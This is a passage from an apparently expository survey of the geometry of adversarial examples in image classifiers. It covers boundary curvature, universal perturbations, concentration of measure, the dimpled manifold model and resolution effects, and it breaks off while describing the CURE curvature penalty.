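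For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.3 and n = 3,072, this length is about 17. A random move that long still crosses the boundary only about 16% of the time, and no length gives more than 50%, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. The direct change of 0.3 alters each pixel value by about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image, compared with more than 75 levels for the random change of 17. This helps explain why random noise so rarely changed the label in Sutton and colleagues' experiment.

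### How curvature shortens the path

At each point, a boundary has a curvature in each direction along it. The plane containing that direction and the normal (the direction perpendicular to the boundary) cuts the boundary in a curve. The size of the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at the point. The curvature is positive if the boundary bends around the input's own region, as a circle bends around its centre, and negative if it bends the other way.

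At each point, a smooth boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 perpendicular principal directions, which include the directions of greatest and least curvature. The curvatures in these directions, called the principal curvatures, are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the score difference, restricted to directions along the boundary and divided by the length of its gradient. Their overall sign is a matter of convention.

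A quadratic model shows their effect. If the nearest boundary point is at height r above x, then after a sideways move of s in a principal direction with curvature κ, the boundary is at a height of about r − κs²/2. A change of length t at an angle θ to the normal therefore crosses when

t cos θ = r − (κ/2) t² sin² θ.

The table gives the length needed when r = 0.3.

| Angle from the normal | κ = −1 | κ = 0 (flat) | κ = 1 |
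|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 45° | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 60° | never | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 80° | never | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| 90° | never | never | 0.77 |

Positive curvature greatly reduces the perturbation that oblique attacks need but does not affect the direct attack. The curvature κ cannot exceed 1/r, because a larger κ would bend the boundary so tightly that some other point on it would be less than r away from x.

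The effect of curvature along a random direction depends on the average of the principal curvatures. Suppose ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 1 and the rest are zero. A line in a typical direction perpendicular to the normal then crosses the boundary after a distance of about 14, whereas it would never cross a flat boundary. If ten of the zero curvatures were −1 instead, they would roughly cancel this effect.

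### One change that fools a classifier on most images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters a classifier's label on most inputs. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that such perturbations exist under two models of the boundary. Both theorems assume, for simplicity, that every input is one unit from its boundary.

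The theorem for flat boundaries applies the r√n argument in fewer dimensions. If the normals near different images all lie in the same m-dimensional subspace, a random change within that subspace needs a length of only about √m. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is at most 9, so the length is about 3. The proven bound is weaker, allowing a length of about 25 to flip 80% of inputs, and the attacker may have to reverse the change for some inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that the normals of deep networks fill a larger subspace, so the flat model doesn't fully explain their vulnerability.

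The theorem for curved boundaries guarantees a single change of length at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that alters the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of inputs. It has two main assumptions:

- Within that distance of almost every input, a quadratic surface bounds the input's region.
- There is one m-dimensional subspace, the same for all inputs, in which the boundary is positively curved. For almost every input, the curvature parameter is at least κ in all but a fraction β of the subspace's directions.

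The parameter κ is half the curvature defined above. If it exceeded 1/2, the boundary would be closer than one unit. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed length is 1.9 for κ = 0.5, 5.6 for κ = 0.1 and 34 for κ = 0.01. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation in a random direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images would need a length of about 55 to cross it. The theorem is therefore informative only if the shared curvature is fairly strong.

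In the proof, a random change from the shared subspace is nearly perpendicular to each input's normal, so it moves the input sideways, as in the last row of the table. Because the curvature is positive, the boundary bends into the input's path. Since a random change succeeds on enough inputs on average, at least one particular change does too.

To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the second derivatives at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the most positively curved directions. Random changes from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled LeNet, a small convolutional network, on nearly 85% of validation images, and were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. An earlier algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Changes from the subspace spanned by the boundary's normals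 fooled the network less often.

This is good evidence for the theorem's prediction, but less direct evidence for its assumptions. The experiment measured average curvature at the nearest boundary points, whereas the theorem requires a minimum curvature over a wider neighbourhood.

### Distances depend on the search

Nobody can calculate the exact distance to a deep network's boundary in general, so researchers use attacks to estimate it. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary may be closer in a direction the search missed. One network's boundary may appear more distant than another's only because its gradients are less useful to the attack.

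Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. They used DeepFool, an attack that replaces the network's scores with linear approximations, moves the input to the boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while test error was still falling. The distances were about the same for training and test images. Results were similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarial training greatly reduced the decline.

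Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in many directions around each image. They first searched for the shortest change that causes an error, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. Each step minimises a combination of the change's length and the inverse of the network's loss, while keeping every pixel within its valid range.

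They applied this to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. They trained ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16 both normally and adversarially, using attacks of Euclidean size 0.5 in the adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 after changes in the first and tenth directions.

| Length of the change | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
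|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.25 of most images even in the tenth direction. The distance kept growing slowly up to the 50th direction, where the search stopped. Architecture made little difference to the ordinary networks. With adversarial training, the larger network had a more distant boundary, but network size mattered much less than the training method.

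If the boundary were a single flat surface, an exact search of this kind would find only one direction, because every direction perpendicular to the normal runs parallel to the boundary. With flat boundaries between ten classes, it would find at most nine. The search found 50 for every image, so the boundary probably bends. The search may instead have been inexact, since if the first direction slightly misses the normal, later ones can still move toward the boundary.

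Evidence suggests that the boundary also stays close in random mixtures of these directions, but Paiton and colleagues left out mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, this removed up to 60% of the mixtures, probably including those with the longest distances. Some exclusions are to be expected, because even a flat boundary would be out of reach for half of all mixtures.

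The results for MNIST were weaker. A change of length 2 in the first direction reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8%, but a change of the same length in the fifth direction left it at 83.5%. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

### How many adversarial dimensions are there?

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) is the source of an older, often quoted estimate that adversarial examples span about 25 dimensions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues also worked with MNIST, and searched for mutually perpendicular changes of Euclidean length 5, about half the length of a typical MNIST image. On average, they found 44 that fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2.

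The number of adversarial dimensions depends heavily on the permitted length of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues looked for perpendicular directions that each point partly along the gradient, rather than starting with the best direction. For a flat boundary at distance r and a permitted length ε, they prove in effect that the largest possible number of such directions is (ε/r)², rounded down and limited by the dimension of the space. Halving the permitted length cuts this number to about a quarter. With ε = 5 and r = 1, even a flat boundary has 25 adversarial dimensions.

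Another problem is that the method clips pixels to their valid range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of directions that was still exactly perpendicular. They stopped their own search on CIFAR-10 at 50, so that figure is not an estimate of the dimension either.

### Is the boundary flat or curved?

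Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most curvatures were approximately zero, and the others were more often strongly negative than strongly positive. The most curved directions were similar across images. The researchers used 100 training images to build a subspace of 200 shared curved directions. LeNet made many more errors when they added noise inside this subspace than outside it, with noise of the same size.

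Adversarial changes also align with these directions more than random changes do. For LeNet, the part of an adversarial change inside the subspace was on average 0.64 times as long as the whole change, compared with 0.25 for a random change. The subspace thus accounts for about 41% of the squared length of an adversarial change and about 6% of that of a random change.

The universal-perturbation theorem requires positive curvature only in a small shared subspace. This is consistent with a general bias towards negative curvature, because the boundary's curvature can be mostly negative outside that subspace.

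Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images and found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every point. The boundary was more curved next to adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved within the subspaces their search found than within random ones. The ordinary network tended to have negative average curvature near images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary between test images and, to a greater extent, near adversarial examples. A test on WideResNet with ten images gave similar results.

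Researchers draw opposite conclusions about whether flat boundaries help or hurt robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to excessive linearity, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to large curvature. Much of this disagreement arises because they are explaining different attacks. An attack designed for one image needs only a nearby boundary, which can be flat, but a small perturbation that works on many images requires the boundaries near those images to have something in common, such as their normals or the directions in which they curve.

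The formulas for computing boundary curvature are also disputed. Paiton and colleagues tested earlier formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius, and reported large errors. The error they reported for the formula Poole and colleagues used in 2016 is exactly what results from counting an extra value of zero for the normal direction, so the formula's other values were correct. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had much larger errors because it uses the gradient without first scaling it to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same expression but describe it as a projection onto the boundary, which requires the scaling. Their measurements are sound if their code included the scaling.

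The networks also differ. Paiton and colleagues used ELU activations, while the earlier group estimated second derivatives from differences between nearby gradients. In a ReLU network, the difference between two gradients depends on how many folds lie between the points, so the measured curvature depends on the step size.

### How much boundary there is near the data

Burfitt and colleagues measured the amount of boundary in a region instead of its distance from particular images. They relied on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth surface of codimension 1, the set of points within ε of it has a volume of

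2ε × (area of the surface) + terms in ε³ and higher powers,

where the later terms depend on curvature. For a unit sphere in three dimensions and ε = 0.1, they add only 0.3%. For small ε, the share of random points that lie within ε of the boundary is therefore nearly proportional to the boundary's area.

To estimate this share, they sampled 100,000 points and attacked each with a single gradient step. The attack sometimes misses a nearby boundary, so the result is a lower bound. It also uses the largest-coordinate distance, although Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance. This matters little if the boundary is nearly flat and has no special orientation, because the Euclidean distance is then almost always about 0.8√n times the other. (Their theorem leaves out the factor √n, but their argument only needs the ratio to be nearly constant.)

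One of their regions consisted of noisy versions of the training images, with each pixel changed by up to 0.2 in most experiments. The volume in this region is the probability that a noisy training image is attackable within ε, where they set ε between 0.002 and 0.003. Another region surrounded the points where the boundary crosses straight lines between training images of different classes.

They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume near training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the volume near training images kept falling after test accuracy had peaked.

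These results link boundary volume to test accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues did not compare boundary volume with accuracy under attack, so it remains unclear whether networks with less boundary near the data are also harder to fool.

### Persistence under random noise

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that doesn't require an adversarial attack. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input and record how often the label stays the same. The 0.7-persistence is the largest σ up to which the label stays the same at least 70% of the time.

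If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, the label stays the same under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The 0.7-persistence is then about 1.9r in any number of dimensions, so it gives the same information as the distance. If the boundary is curved, the persistence also depends on the shape of the region around the input.

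The table gives average persistence for some of the networks tested. The ImageNet figures are for photographs of goldfinches. The useful comparison is within each row.

| Network | Data | Natural images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | MNIST | 0.793 | 0.0929 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | MNIST | 0.65 | 0.56 |
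| Single layer, strongest regularisation | MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |

Adversarial examples were much less persistent than natural images in the large networks, by a factor of 13 for VGG-16. Bell and colleagues take this as strong evidence that adversarial examples lie inside cones or highly curved parts of the wrong class's region. Persistence also dropped sharply where the path from a goldfinch image to its adversarial version crossed the boundary.

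A flat boundary could produce both findings. Many attacks stop soon after crossing the boundary, which leaves the adversarial example closer to it than the original image was. If the boundary were flat, VGG-16's factor of 13 would only mean that the natural images were 13 times as far from it as the adversarial examples. Persistence also falls to zero at any smooth boundary, because small random noise added to a point there moves it to each side about half the time.

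The last row of the table supports this reading. A single-layer network has flat boundaries between classes, yet its adversarial examples were six times as persistent as natural images. The attack had to change the images by a large Euclidean distance, nearly 8 on average, and the resulting examples evidently lay well inside the wrong region. A fairer test of curvature would compare points at equal distances on either side of the boundary.

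Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which straight lines cross the boundary. Lines from test images to adversarial examples crossed closer to perpendicular than lines between pairs of test images. We would expect this from an attack that searches for a short path across the boundary, even if the boundary were flat.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Paiton and colleagues report a positive correlation between curvature and vulnerability but give no coefficient. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training changed several things at once, including the distance to the boundary and the mix of wrong classes nearby. That mix became more varied for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-50 and for six in WideResNet.

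Some correlation between robustness and flatness would appear even if curvature had no effect on robustness. Suppose training enlarges the whole boundary around an image by a factor of three without changing its shape. The distance r triples and every curvature κ falls to a third, so the more robust network has a flatter boundary only because of the change in scale. The limit κ ≤ 1/r has a similar effect, since a distant boundary can't have a large positive curvature at its nearest point. The product κr doesn't change with scale, so it would be a better quantity to compare across networks.

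Curvature at the nearest boundary point also cannot change the length of the smallest adversarial change, which is r by definition, but it affects how many other directions contain small adversarial changes. The experiment with random changes from the curved subspace is better evidence than the correlation that curvature plays a causal role, because the theory predicted which directions would work before the test. But that result concerns universal perturbations, and a network without them could still have its boundary very close to every image. Deliberately flattening the boundary is a more direct test, provided that the experiment separates the effect of flattening from any change in distance.

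## Does high dimension put the boundary close to the data?

If inputs were spread evenly over a high-dimensional space, almost all of them would be close to the boundary of any classifier that divides the space evenly. This effect is called concentration of measure. Real images are not spread evenly, so it does not prove that their adversarial examples are unavoidable. A second explanation is that images lie near a thin surface, the data manifold, and that training has little control over the boundary away from it. Both explanations involve high dimension, but only concentration would make every classifier vulnerable, so a more robust classifier could exist if the second explanation is correct.

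### Concentration on a sphere

Consider a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and any region that fills half of its surface. The share of the surface that is further than ε from the region is at most

exp(−(n − 2)ε²/2).

This follows from Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, which states that a hemisphere has the smallest neighbourhood of all such regions. Distances are measured along the surface, but for small ε they nearly equal Euclidean distances. The table gives the shares for ε = 0.1.

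| Dimension n | Upper bound for any half | Actual share for a hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2.0% | 0.26% |
| 3,072 | 0.00002% | 0.0000015% |

If a classifier divides the sphere equally between two labels, the bound applies to both halves. In 784 dimensions, at most 4% of the sphere is then more than 0.1 from the boundary, whatever the shape of the regions. An MNIST digit has length about 10, so the equivalent distance is 1. The typical distance is of order |x|/√n, as it was for random weights, but this result holds for any such classifier when the inputs are random.

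Rare errors are also close to most inputs. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere in 784 dimensions, at least half of all inputs are within about 0.083 of an error, and at least 99% are within about 0.17. In 3,072 dimensions, these distances halve.

All of this assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly. If they form two tight clusters at opposite poles and the boundary is the equator, every input is about 1.57 from the boundary. Nearly the whole surface is still within 0.1 of the equator, but none of the data lie there.

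Pixel values fill a cube, not a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the cube in 2019, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate with a correction. Suppose a class has probability density at most U, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube. An input from the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

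1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and this probability would be at least 99.3% at ε = 1 in any dimension. But if each pixel of an MNIST class varied over only half of its range, the class would fill at most 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, so U would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴. The bound would then be uninformative until ε reached about 13, which is more than the length of a typical MNIST image.

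### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a more realistic model of the data. They draw a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers, and a generator g turns it into an image g(z). Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L and no label has a probability above 1/2. Then for every classifier, the probability that an image is within η of another generated image with a different label is at least

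1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

The bound is 83% for η = 2L and 98.6% for η = 3L. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that most latent vectors are near a change of label. The generator stretches that distance by a factor of at most L. A sharper version of the bound also depends on the number of classes. With two equally likely labels, at least 68% of images are within L of a different label, and with ten, at least 89% are.

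Whether 2L is a small change depends on the generator. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi scale the images so that their average length matches that of z, which is about √d, or 10 when d = 100. In that case, a change of 2L is about a fifth of the average image's length if L = 1, but about equal to it if L = 5. A generator that switches from pandas to wombats over a short latent distance must have a large L.

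The theorem also proves only that a small change to an image can switch the classifier's label. The new image is a valid output of the generator, so its correct label may have changed too. The theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision. If people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

A second theorem in the paper concerns changes that move an image off the data manifold. We can turn any classifier f into a new one that replaces each input with the closest generated image and then applies f. Suppose f gives a generated image x the same label as every generated image within r of it. Then no change v shorter than r/2 can fool the new classifier at x. The generated image closest to x + v is at most |v| from x + v, because x itself is that close, so it is at most 2|v| from x. That is less than r, so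 f gives it the same label as x.

In principle, a classifier can keep at least half of the safe distance when an attacker is allowed to leave the manifold. If a trained network loses much more than half, the cause is the network's boundary, not the data.

### Boundaries that tilt along thin directions

In an example from the first section, all the data lie on a horizontal axis, and a boundary that runs almost along the axis still labels them correctly. Tanay and Griffin (2016) call this boundary tilting and analyse it for linear classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They start from the boundary halfway between the average images of two classes. Tilting this boundary about the midpoint by an angle δ brings it closer to both average images, multiplying its distance from each by cos δ.

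Tilting barely affects accuracy if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. For example, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs, but brings a typical input about six times closer to the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin predicted that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, would reduce the tilt. They tested this by training linear support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest with intermediate regularisation. With weak regularisation, the classifiers overfitted by tilting along directions of low variance. They never tilted along directions with no variance, since that cannot help them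 fit the training data.

Rescaling every input direction to have equal variance before training can make the tilt extreme. When they did this, the classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to flip a label. They suggest that a nonlinear form of tilting explains adversarial examples in deep networks, but their experiments cover only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

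### The codimension argument

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) extends the argument to curved data manifolds. To be robust within ε, a classifier must be correct everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. For MNIST images, the tube has 784 dimensions, while the manifold may have only 15. A network can therefore classify every point on the manifold correctly and still be wrong in much of the tube. Vulnerability should increase with codimension, because there are more directions away from the data.

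Small changes in a score along many directions can add up. Suppose a linear score changes at a rate of 1 along the manifold and 0.1 in each of c perpendicular directions. Its gradient then has length √(1 + 0.01c), so the boundary is closer by this factor for an attacker who can leave the manifold than for one who must stay on it. The factor is about 3 for c = 770 and 5.6 for c = 3,040.

Some learning methods can be robust even when the codimension is high. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust if the training points cover the manifold densely enough, and that the required density depends on the manifold's dimension, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. In their experiments on artificial data and MNIST, some learning algorithms were less sensitive to codimension than others.

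### A theorem about the dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a version of this prediction for two-layer ReLU networks. The ambient dimension D is the number of input coordinates, and the intrinsic dimension d is the number needed to describe the data locally. Estimates of d range from 13 to 38 for MNIST and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, depending on the method.

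In their model, the data form clusters in d dimensions, each with one label. The model places these clusters in D dimensions, gives each its own random shift, and adds a little noise to every point. Training continues until the network's weights converge in direction to a solution of the maximum-margin conditions, as in the work of Vardi and colleagues. The network then labels new data correctly with high probability, but the change needed to fool it shrinks as D − d grows, and the largest coordinate of that change tends to zero.

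In the proof, each unit's weight vector after convergence is a weighted sum of training points, so its component perpendicular to the original d dimensions comes only from the random shifts and the noise. All points in a cluster have the same shift and the same label, so the network learns to use the shift to predict the label. An attacker can exploit this by changing the shift. The weakness resembles the one in Prach and Lampert's example, in which a classifier relies on one tiny but informative coordinate.

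Melamed and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2023 for data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. They attribute the vulnerability to the weights perpendicular to the data, which training leaves at their random starting values. Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability disappears if training converges, because the other weights keep growing until the starting values no longer matter. They accept that it may matter in practice, because training stops after finitely many steps.

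### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a trained network's boundary runs alongside the data manifold instead of cutting across it. Training first pulls the boundary close to the manifold (clinging), then forms shallow dents in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side (dimpling). A small step off the manifold is therefore enough to cross the boundary. Such a step would look like noise to a person because it does not move the image towards real images of another class.

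They saw both phases in small networks trained on points from a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This conflicts with the measurements of Mickisch and colleagues, who found that the distance rose sharply early in training and declined only later.

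For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. They compared ordinary attacks with attacks restricted to directions along or perpendicular to the manifold. The table gives the length of the restricted changes relative to that of ordinary ones. The last column gives the ratio expected along the manifold if the boundary were flat and randomly oriented, about √(n/k).

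| Collection | Perpendicular to the manifold | Along the manifold | Along the manifold, random flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold needed much larger changes, as the model predicts. But a randomly oriented boundary would produce a similar pattern, because most directions are perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. Only the CIFAR-10 result exceeds what a random boundary would give. On MNIST, the boundary was much easier to reach along the manifold than a random one would be.

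The approximation of the manifold is also coarse. CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 7.9 from their reconstructions, while an ordinary adversarial change was only about 0.3 long. The experiment therefore cannot reliably show whether such a small change leaves the true data manifold.

The best-known rival account comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that networks use predictive but fragile patterns in images, which they called non-robust features. In one experiment, they altered images to fool a network, then trained a second network on those images with the first network's wrong labels. The second network still classified many ordinary test images correctly, so they concluded that the altered images contained patterns that do predict those labels.

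Shamir and colleagues reply that the dimpled boundary can also explain this result. Suppose the first network's boundary runs ε below each cat picture and ε above each guacamole picture. An attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamole up by 2ε. The second network learns to call the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamole "cat". If its boundary is also ε from its training images, the boundary ends up where the first one was, so the second network labels the original pictures correctly.

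They regard the two accounts as compatible and take directions off the manifold to correspond to non-robust features. But the accounts differ on adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expect it to make a network rely on different features, while the dimpled manifold model predicts that the boundary will stay much the same but with deeper dents.

Shamir and colleagues leave open why the same adversarial example often fools several networks. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi offer a partial answer for data from a smooth generator. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and neither gives any label to more than 45% of them, some change of length 3L or less fools both classifiers for at least 88% of images. The dimpled manifold model remains informal. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) tried to develop a mathematical theory that could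 support it, but left a central conjecture for later research.

### Why large random noise often fails

Sutton and colleagues found that random changes up to twice the size of a successful attack almost never fooled their CIFAR-10 networks. They also tried larger noise and other image datasets, again with 2,000 random changes per image. The last two columns give the share of attackable images that the network mislabeled under at least one random change.

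| Test images | Attackable | Noise up to 5 times as large | Noise up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97% | not tested | 1.4% |

The first three rows are typical results for networks that distinguish two classes, while the ImageNet networks distinguish 1,000.

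Most noise fails to cross the boundary because it runs almost parallel to it, as the previous section explained, but that does not account for all of these results. If the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network were flat, a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one would cross it about once in 70 million tries. With 2,000 tries per image, noise should fool only about 0.003% of images, but it fooled 41%. The boundary must therefore bend towards the images in many places, or the attack's estimate of its distance must be too high.

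Sutton and colleagues prove that a classifier in high dimensions, even a linear one, can be accurate and resistant to random noise yet vulnerable to small attacks. They also construct a case in which random noise does reveal the vulnerability, because the typical distance to the boundary tends to zero as the dimension grows. On CIFAR-10, training with large random noise greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks much harder to attack.

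*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory around this distinction between how much of the data lies near a boundary and whether a particular attack method can reach that boundary.

### How much of the space real images fill

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images meet the assumptions of concentration theory. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated images labelled by which of ten generators made them (ResynthDB).

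A theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal says that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of it fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially with n. To test for this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images varied most. They then calculated

λ = −log(volume of the box)/n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ), so a larger λ means a smaller box. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the average side shrank from 45% to 5% of the pixel range. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

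These values make the cube bound useless for such images. Even at λ = 0.80, it becomes informative only when the mean squared change per coordinate is about 0.25, or half the full range for a typical pixel value. The attacks in the study needed far smaller changes.

The estimates of λ are rough. To get enough images, the researchers rotated, cropped and otherwise edited the originals to make at least 30,000 copies per class. At 96 by 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 coordinates, and a box fitted to so few images is too thin in some directions. For independent random noise, this error would raise λ by about 0.4 between the two resolutions, much less than the measured rises of 1.4 to 2.1. But edited copies of the same few hundred photographs are not independent, so the error could be larger.

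Localisation removes one obstacle to robustness but does not guarantee it, because two classes can each occupy a tiny volume and still be very close together.

### Do larger images make attacks easier?

In the same study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how vulnerability changes with resolution. They shrank each photograph to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, so the content stayed the same. They trained four kinds of network with no defence, with adversarial training, and with two methods that clean the image first. This gave 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

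The table gives the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change is a root mean square over all pixel values, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Collection | 64 by 64 | 400 by 400 | Reduction in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 22 times |

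Larger images were therefore easier to attack per pixel, but the total Euclidean length of the change rose, from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed and from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30, because the larger images have 39 times as many coordinates. If the boundary had stayed at the same Euclidean distance, as the cube bound suggests for evenly spread data, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39.

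Tanay and Griffin found no such effect for linear classifiers. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. The Euclidean change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the image's width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but little new detail, whereas a higher-resolution photograph contains fine textures that a network can learn to use.

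The 2026 study also tested targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. On VegSeed, these needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of ordinary attacks at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this extra change should disappear as the dimension grows, but their theorem also assumes a bounded density U. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

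They leave open whether the higher vulnerability comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks. Higher dimension does not by itself make a classifier more vulnerable, as a simple construction shows. A classifier can average each 4 by 4 block of pixels in a 256 by 256 image and give the resulting 64 by 64 image to a network trained on such images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change per pixel, so an attacker must change the large image at least as much per pixel as the small one. However, averaging loses detail, and in the study the networks for smaller images were typically less accurate on unaltered images.

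## What happens to robustness when the boundary is reshaped?

Penalising curvature during training makes networks much harder to attack, so low curvature is probably more than a side effect of robustness. However, the penalty acts on the network's loss and only indirectly on its boundary, and it changes how far the boundary lies from the inputs as well as its shape. Theorems from late 2026 address which boundary is best when an attacker can move every input a little. Other researchers look for the cause of vulnerability in the network's hidden layers.

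### A penalty on changes in the gradient

Adversarial training flattens the boundary, but this could be a by-product of whatever makes the network robust. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalised curvature directly. Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss at an image x with its correct label. Their method, CURE, works as follows:

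1. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(x).
2. Replace each coordinate of the gradient with its sign, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction z.
3. Move a distance h in the direction z and compute the gradient again.
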